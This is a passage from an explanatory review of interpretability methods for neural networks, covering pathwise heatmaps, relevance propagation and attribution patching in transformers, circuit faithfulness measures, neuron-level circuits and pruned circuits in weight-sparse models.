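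Lu and colleagues then tested the path by fixing parts of the network at their average values. On sentences with a second noun, the intact model chose the right verb form 87% of the time. Keeping only the main path from the subject gave 70%, and keeping everything except that path gave 51%, about the same as guessing. Removing the matching path from the second noun raised accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that this path carried misleading information.

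The drop to 51% overstates the role of the single path. To remove that path, the researchers fixed two of the model's states at the subject, which also blocked every other path through those states. The 70% result is better evidence because it shows that the model could still do part of the task when everything except the kept states was held constant.

### Pathwise explanation of ReLU networks

In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) make heatmaps from sums of paths. Their "path" can contain several units per layer, so it is a subnetwork in the sense used here. They multiply the weights along every chain inside it, add the products for each input, and multiply each sum by the input's value. Without biases, the heatmap is therefore the sum of the contributions of the paths they kept.

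The method selects units layer by layer, starting from the last hidden layer:

1. It computes how much each unit contributes to every class's logit through the units already selected.
2. It applies the softmax function to these contributions, which gives each unit a score for the class being explained.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring units, up to a fixed number per layer, if their score exceeds 1 divided by the number of classes.

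The user also chooses how many layers to include. Below the last of these, the method uses the network's ordinary gradient.

In the two-class version of the example, where b1 and b2 are the logits of classes A and B, a1 contributes 6 to A and 3 to B, so its score for class A is 0.95. Unit a2 contributes −1 to A and +1 to B, so its score is 0.12, below the threshold of 0.5. The method therefore keeps only a1, and the heatmap assigns a relevance of 4 to x1 and 2 to x2. The basic rule, which includes a2, assigns them 2 and 3. Setting either input to zero lowers the class A logit by 3, so this test supports neither ranking.

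Lim and colleagues see leaving out units like a2 as an advantage, because an explanation that mixes evidence for and against a class is harder to interpret. They also start paths from single units to separate parts of an explanation. For a picture of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear.

They compared their heatmaps with six other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using ten ImageNet classes, and on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The table leaves out plain gradients, which did worse than the pathwise method on five of the six measures. The numbers are areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion, which removes the most relevant pixels first.

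| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-18, insertion | ResNet-18, deletion | CIFAR-10, insertion | CIFAR-10, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 | 0.689 | 0.180 | 0.742 | **0.142** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 | 0.713 | **0.172** | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | **0.168** | 0.704 | 0.181 | 0.772 | 0.163 |
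| Guided backpropagation | 0.920 | 0.275 | 0.732 | 0.225 | 0.677 | 0.386 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.928 | 0.438 | 0.762 | 0.246 | 0.683 | 0.396 |
| Pathwise explanation | **0.936** | 0.179 | **0.805** | 0.179 | **0.833** | 0.239 |

The pathwise method was best at insertion on all three networks but never at deletion, and on CIFAR-10 its deletion score was much worse than that of gradient times input. This fits the way it selects units, because it favours those that support the class over others, and insertion tests whether the chosen pixels are enough to produce that class. Like the comparison by Khakzar and colleagues, this one includes gradient times input but no LRP composite.

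Lim and colleagues also counted how often each hidden unit of VGG-16 appeared in the paths of a class. Most units appeared either very often or almost never. The frequent units differed considerably between classes, even for huskies and red foxes, which look alike. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that each class has a common path.

The selection rule probably produces some of this difference, because a unit qualifies only if it favours the explained class, and in the last hidden layer that depends largely on its fixed weights to the logits. The counts show which units the method tends to choose, but the researchers did not remove the frequent units to see whether the network could still recognise the class.

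## Relevance propagation in language-model circuits

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a logit for every token that could come next. Relevance propagation can start from a token's logit just as it starts from the logit of an image class.

Since a single logit need not explain why one token won, researchers choose tasks in which two tokens compete. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The quantity to explain is the logit difference:

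m = logit of "have" − logit of "has"

The difference m equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same number. It can be large even when both words are very unlikely, so it does not show whether the model would write either one.

A circuit is a subnetwork said to produce one such behaviour. The models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions, and an MLP, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. A hidden unit here means one neuron in an MLP's hidden layer, though researchers often count the same neuron at two positions as two units.

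### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is ablation with a replacement value from another input. In a typical pair, the original sentence has a plural subject and the patch sentence has a singular one. The effect of a component n, averaged over many pairs, is:

effect(n) = m(original input, with n's activation from the patch input) − m(original input)

In the example network, the original input (2, 1) gives a logit of 7, and the patch input (1, 2) gives a logit of 8. Patching a2 lowers its activation from 1 to 0 and raises the logit by 0.5. Patching a3 raises its activation from 0 to 1 and also raises the logit by 0.5, so patching a unit that is inactive on the original input can change the logit. Patching a1 changes nothing, because its activation is 3 on both inputs.

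The result of patching can also depend on its direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising inserts a patch activation into the original run to test whether a component is necessary, while denoising inserts an original activation into the patch run to test whether the component is sufficient. The two tests can give different results when two components duplicate each other, as when a network can recognise a dog from either of two image patches.

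Activation patching requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimate(n) = (patch activation − original activation) × gradient of m with respect to n

For the pair of inputs above, these estimates are exact. With a blank patch input (x1 = x2 = 0), the estimate for a1 is −7.5, but the actual effect is −6.5. This is the same discrepancy as between gradient times activation and zero ablation. The errors can be much larger in transformers, which contain more kinds of nonlinear steps.

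### Propagation rules for transformers

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a quantity from LRP, drawing on rules that earlier researchers had developed for the parts of a transformer.

| Part | Computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Freeze the standard deviation |
| Activation function | x × s(x) | Freeze s(x) |
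| Attention | Sum of attention weights × values | Freeze the attention weights |
| Product of two signals | u × v | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | Sum of weights × activations | Basic, epsilon or gamma rule |

Freezing a quantity means treating its value on the current input as a constant in the backward pass. The forward pass stays the same.

Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters a layer. Doubling all the inputs to this step leaves its output almost unchanged, so their gradient-times-activation scores add up to almost zero and relevance is lost. Treating the denominator as a constant makes the step linear, so the scores add up to the output.

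Many transformers use an activation function called GELU, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = −0.75, the output is −0.17 but the gradient is almost zero, so gradient times activation gives the input almost no relevance. Freezing the multiplier at its value of 0.23 makes the slope equal to the output divided by the input. DeepLIFT's main rule gives the same slope when the reference is zero.

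Gradient times activation double-counts products. If an MLP multiplies u = 2 by v = 3, each factor gets a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12 even though the product is 6. Halving the gradient gives each factor a score of 3, which makes the total correct.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from the positions it reads. The weights also depend on the input, but if they are held fixed during propagation, relevance passes only through the values. The explanation then covers what the head copied, but not why it attended to those positions.

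### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) gives each component the following score, again averaged over pairs:

score(n) = (patch activation − original activation) × ρ(n)

Here ρ(n) is the component's relevance divided by its activation. In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule makes ρ equal to the gradient, so relevance patching and attribution patching give the same scores in the example network. Any advantage relevance patching has in transformers must come from the special rules.

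To test relevance patching, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must work out which of two people received something. In each pair, the patch prompt swapped the two people's roles. They estimated the effects of patching the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and computed the correlation between the estimated and actual effects. The table compares these correlations for attribution patching (AtP) and relevance patching.

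| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
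| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

Relevance patching improves most on attribution patching for MLP outputs. On GPT-2 Large, it reached a correlation of 0.956 for these outputs, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. A few large errors can sharply lower a correlation, and attribution patching was particularly unreliable for the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, so some of the low values may reflect errors in one layer more than a general failure.

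For attention outputs, the correlations for relevance patching and attribution patching were within about 0.03 of each other in six of the eight models, and attribution patching was slightly better on GPT-2 Small. The test did not use the frozen-attention rule, so it doesn't show whether that rule would help. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, relevance patching was better throughout, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, so it is unclear how well it works on larger models.

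The test also covers whole layer outputs rather than hidden units, and it measures correlation with the effect of patching one component at a time. Even a method with a perfect correlation would miss backup components, such as the dormant attention heads that Gong and colleagues identified in GPT-2-small on the same task.

### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

Scores for single components don't show whether a group of them can produce the behaviour. The usual test replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations. Let M be the full model, C the model with only the circuit intact, M∖C the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Then:

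faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Confusingly, a lower completeness value means a more complete circuit.

In the example's two-input data set, the first-layer averages are 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The full network's logit on the original input is 7, and it becomes 7.5 when all three units are set to their averages. Keeping a2 and a3 at their actual values of 1 and 0 gives 7, so this circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Setting those two to their averages and keeping a1 at its actual value gives 7.5, so the circuit's completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect. The circuit containing only a1 has a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 1, even though a1 has almost all the relevance under the basic rule.

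The results differ because relevance divides up the whole logit, whereas these measures capture only what distinguishes this input from the average. With zero ablation, the ranking would be very different. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit together with its patching setting, meaning which activations the test replaces and where the replacement values come from.

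### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers had generally assumed that single neurons were a poor unit for circuits, so many used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 such features accounted for most of the model's subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

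Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons by counting an MLP's outputs to the residual stream instead of the activations in its hidden layer. Each output is a weighted sum of all the hidden activations, so the effect of a few important neurons spreads across all the outputs. The activation function, by contrast, acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to serve particular purposes.

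They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four types of sentence. For each type, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs. When they ranked units by integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Ranking by relevance patching closed this gap. With about 200 neurons, both measures were nearly perfect, and the ranking took one backward pass instead of ten.

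Most of the gain in sparsity therefore came from choosing different units, and a smaller part came from LRP. Relevance patching also improved circuits built from MLP outputs or the residual stream. It helped only slightly with autoencoder features of MLP outputs, and not at all with those of the residual stream. The advantage of neurons over MLP outputs also held when the researchers ranked units without patch inputs, using zero as the reference.

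Another advantage of neurons over autoencoder features is that they are part of the model itself, so circuits built from them need no error term. An autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so its circuits may include an error term that has no interpretation. In Pythia-70M, removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance.

The 200 neurons are part of a larger mechanism, because the test ablates only the kind of unit under study and leaves the attention heads running. The connections are also far from sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

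They also traced a circuit for one question, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit contained 257 neurons, each with at least 0.5% of the explained score. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

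This is direct evidence that these groups affect the answer, although multiplying activations by up to four, or reversing their sign, can push them outside their normal range. The relevance scores are less conclusive because they started from the sum of the five largest logits. They show why these five tokens scored highly, but not why "Austin" scored higher than the other four.

### A circuit that shrinks during training

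Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used relevance patching to follow subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. They used the ranking only to find candidates, which they then tested by intervention with two measures:

necessity = (G − G with the circuit at its averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the circuit's activations swapped) / (G − G on the other sentence)

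G is the logit difference between the two verb forms. The swapped activations come from the same sentence with the subject changed from singular to plural or vice versa. Unlike the faithfulness test, this sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model running normally.

Pythia-1B learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of its training. Its accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Between those two points, the number of neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on both measures fell from about 555 to 31, and the main attention head carrying the information to the verb changed. A circuit's sparsity and components can therefore change substantially while the model's accuracy stays similar.

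The same pattern appeared in most versions of Pythia-410M. In one, the number of neurons fell from 462 to about six. The exceptions were two versions that had setbacks in training. Their neuron counts jumped suddenly, and one still needed about 255 neurons at the end.

Yao and colleagues then built a circuit for the final Pythia-1B from 18 neurons and one attention head. They combined relevance scores with other evidence and removed redundant neurons one at a time. On 192 test pairs, G was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for the others. Setting the circuit's activations to their averages lowered G to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping them with activations from the other sentences lowered G to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%.

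Most of this comes from the attention head, which scored 67% and 68% on its own. The comparison group contained the same head and about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit, but scored only 5 percentage points higher on each measure. That group excludes the first layer's MLP because ablating it damaged the model's predictions too broadly. A second attention head also carries some of the information. The circuit is a good account of one route through the network, as the researchers say, but not of the complete mechanism. It also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%, but failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

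The ranking of neurons depended on where Yao and colleagues stopped the gradient. A neuron can affect the output directly, through the residual stream and attention, or indirectly, by changing neurons in later MLPs. They blocked the gradient at all other MLPs, which limits each score to the direct paths. The rankings with and without this block shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

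Neither choice is clearly right, because blocking the gradient undervalues neurons that act through later ones, while letting it through can credit both an early neuron and a later one for the same effect. The main findings held either way. All 18 neurons were in the top 35 of both rankings, and the 16 highest-ranked neurons recovered much more of the available effect at the end of training than at step 2,000. The top few neurons are therefore fairly robust to this choice here, but the exact membership of a 1,000-neuron circuit depends heavily on it.

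### Learned attributions and a flawed circuit score

Relevance patching was the best attribution method that Arora and colleagues tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of circuit tasks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, later obtained much higher scores by learning the ranking. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random number k of components to keep.
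2. Turn the current scores into gates between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component at a mixture of its ordinary activation and its activation on the patch input, using the gate as the mixing weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer.

Because k changes at every step, the method produces one ranking for circuits of all sizes. Averaged over k, the first step reproduces integrated gradients, and later steps can correct its errors. The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In the researchers' own tests, it significantly outperformed every alternative, including AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. AttnLRP and other strong methods produced rankings similar to the learned one, while the weaker gradient methods differed from it mainly on MLPs, not attention heads.

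But a high score does not mean a circuit is faithful. The benchmark's score is the area under the faithfulness curve for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the components. Circuits that matched the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference in favor of the correct token was, on average, several times the full model's. Leaving out components that reduce this difference can produce such a score, just as removing a2 raises the logit in the example network.

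Arora, Acharya and colleagues criticise the score because very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others. They also point out that the area depends mostly on large circuits. Half of it comes from circuits with more than 50% of the components, where even a random ranking gets about 0.25, while circuits with less than 1% contribute almost nothing.

The proposed compactness measure records how often the circuit prefers the right token, giving equal weight to each doubling of circuit size. On this measure, the learned ranking was better than integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly worse for others. Compactness is a better measure of sparsity, but it does not test whether the circuit computes its answer as the full model does. A circuit can get the maximum score even if it exaggerates the model's preference or arrives at it through a different computation.

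### Small circuits with the wrong mechanism

This problem is clearest in an approach that trains the model itself to have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 two-choice tasks, they then learned a mask that kept as few units as possible while holding the task loss at a target level. Units outside the mask were set to their average values.

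The circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. One circuit, which determines whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string, had 12 units and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance on their tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. However, weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

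The best evidence for these circuits comes from using them to predict the unpruned model's errors. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause errors.

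Other pruned circuits have failed such checks. A researcher who replicated the method on models trained on simple English stories also found that weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But pruning produced a circuit even for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit achieved over 95% accuracy with about 30 units, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 units for similar performance.

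Some circuits for real tasks used mechanisms that the full model did not. In one, an attention head attended equally to all positions, although in the full model it attended mostly to the name. In others, units responded to different things before and after pruning. This broadens the silent-unit objection, since a unit can be active in both networks and still function differently in each.

Testing on new inputs exposed a further error. The researcher pruned a model on sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the right pronoun matches the first person. A circuit can choose the pronoun by using the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the second strategy. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it and almost always failed on the same-gender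 sentences.

Normalisation can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Removing most units shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then amplifies what is left, so a few units can have an effect that would otherwise take many. Freezing the normalisation scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits, but it improved performance on the new sentences in only one of two models.

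The replication used zero ablation, which generally gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used in the original work, so it may overstate the original procedure's failures. The failures it found concern the pruning method, not weight-sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require stricter tests.

The objection applies most strongly to methods that optimise a circuit's performance directly. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with learned masks than by ranking units with gradients, but some of that reduction could come from shortcuts the full model doesn't use. Relevance patching ranks units by their contribution to the full model's computation, so it is less likely to find such shortcuts. Its circuits still need testing, because ablating everything else can change what the kept units do.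 Yao and colleagues' swap test reduces this risk by leaving the rest of the model running.

Very small circuits can be tested exhaustively. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections. For 19 of the resulting circuits, the researchers tested every subset of connections, 5,952 in all. In the worst case, their method had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough. Such a search can establish that a circuit is as small as possible, but it cannot establish that the circuit is the only one, as the two circuits of Chen and colleagues showed.
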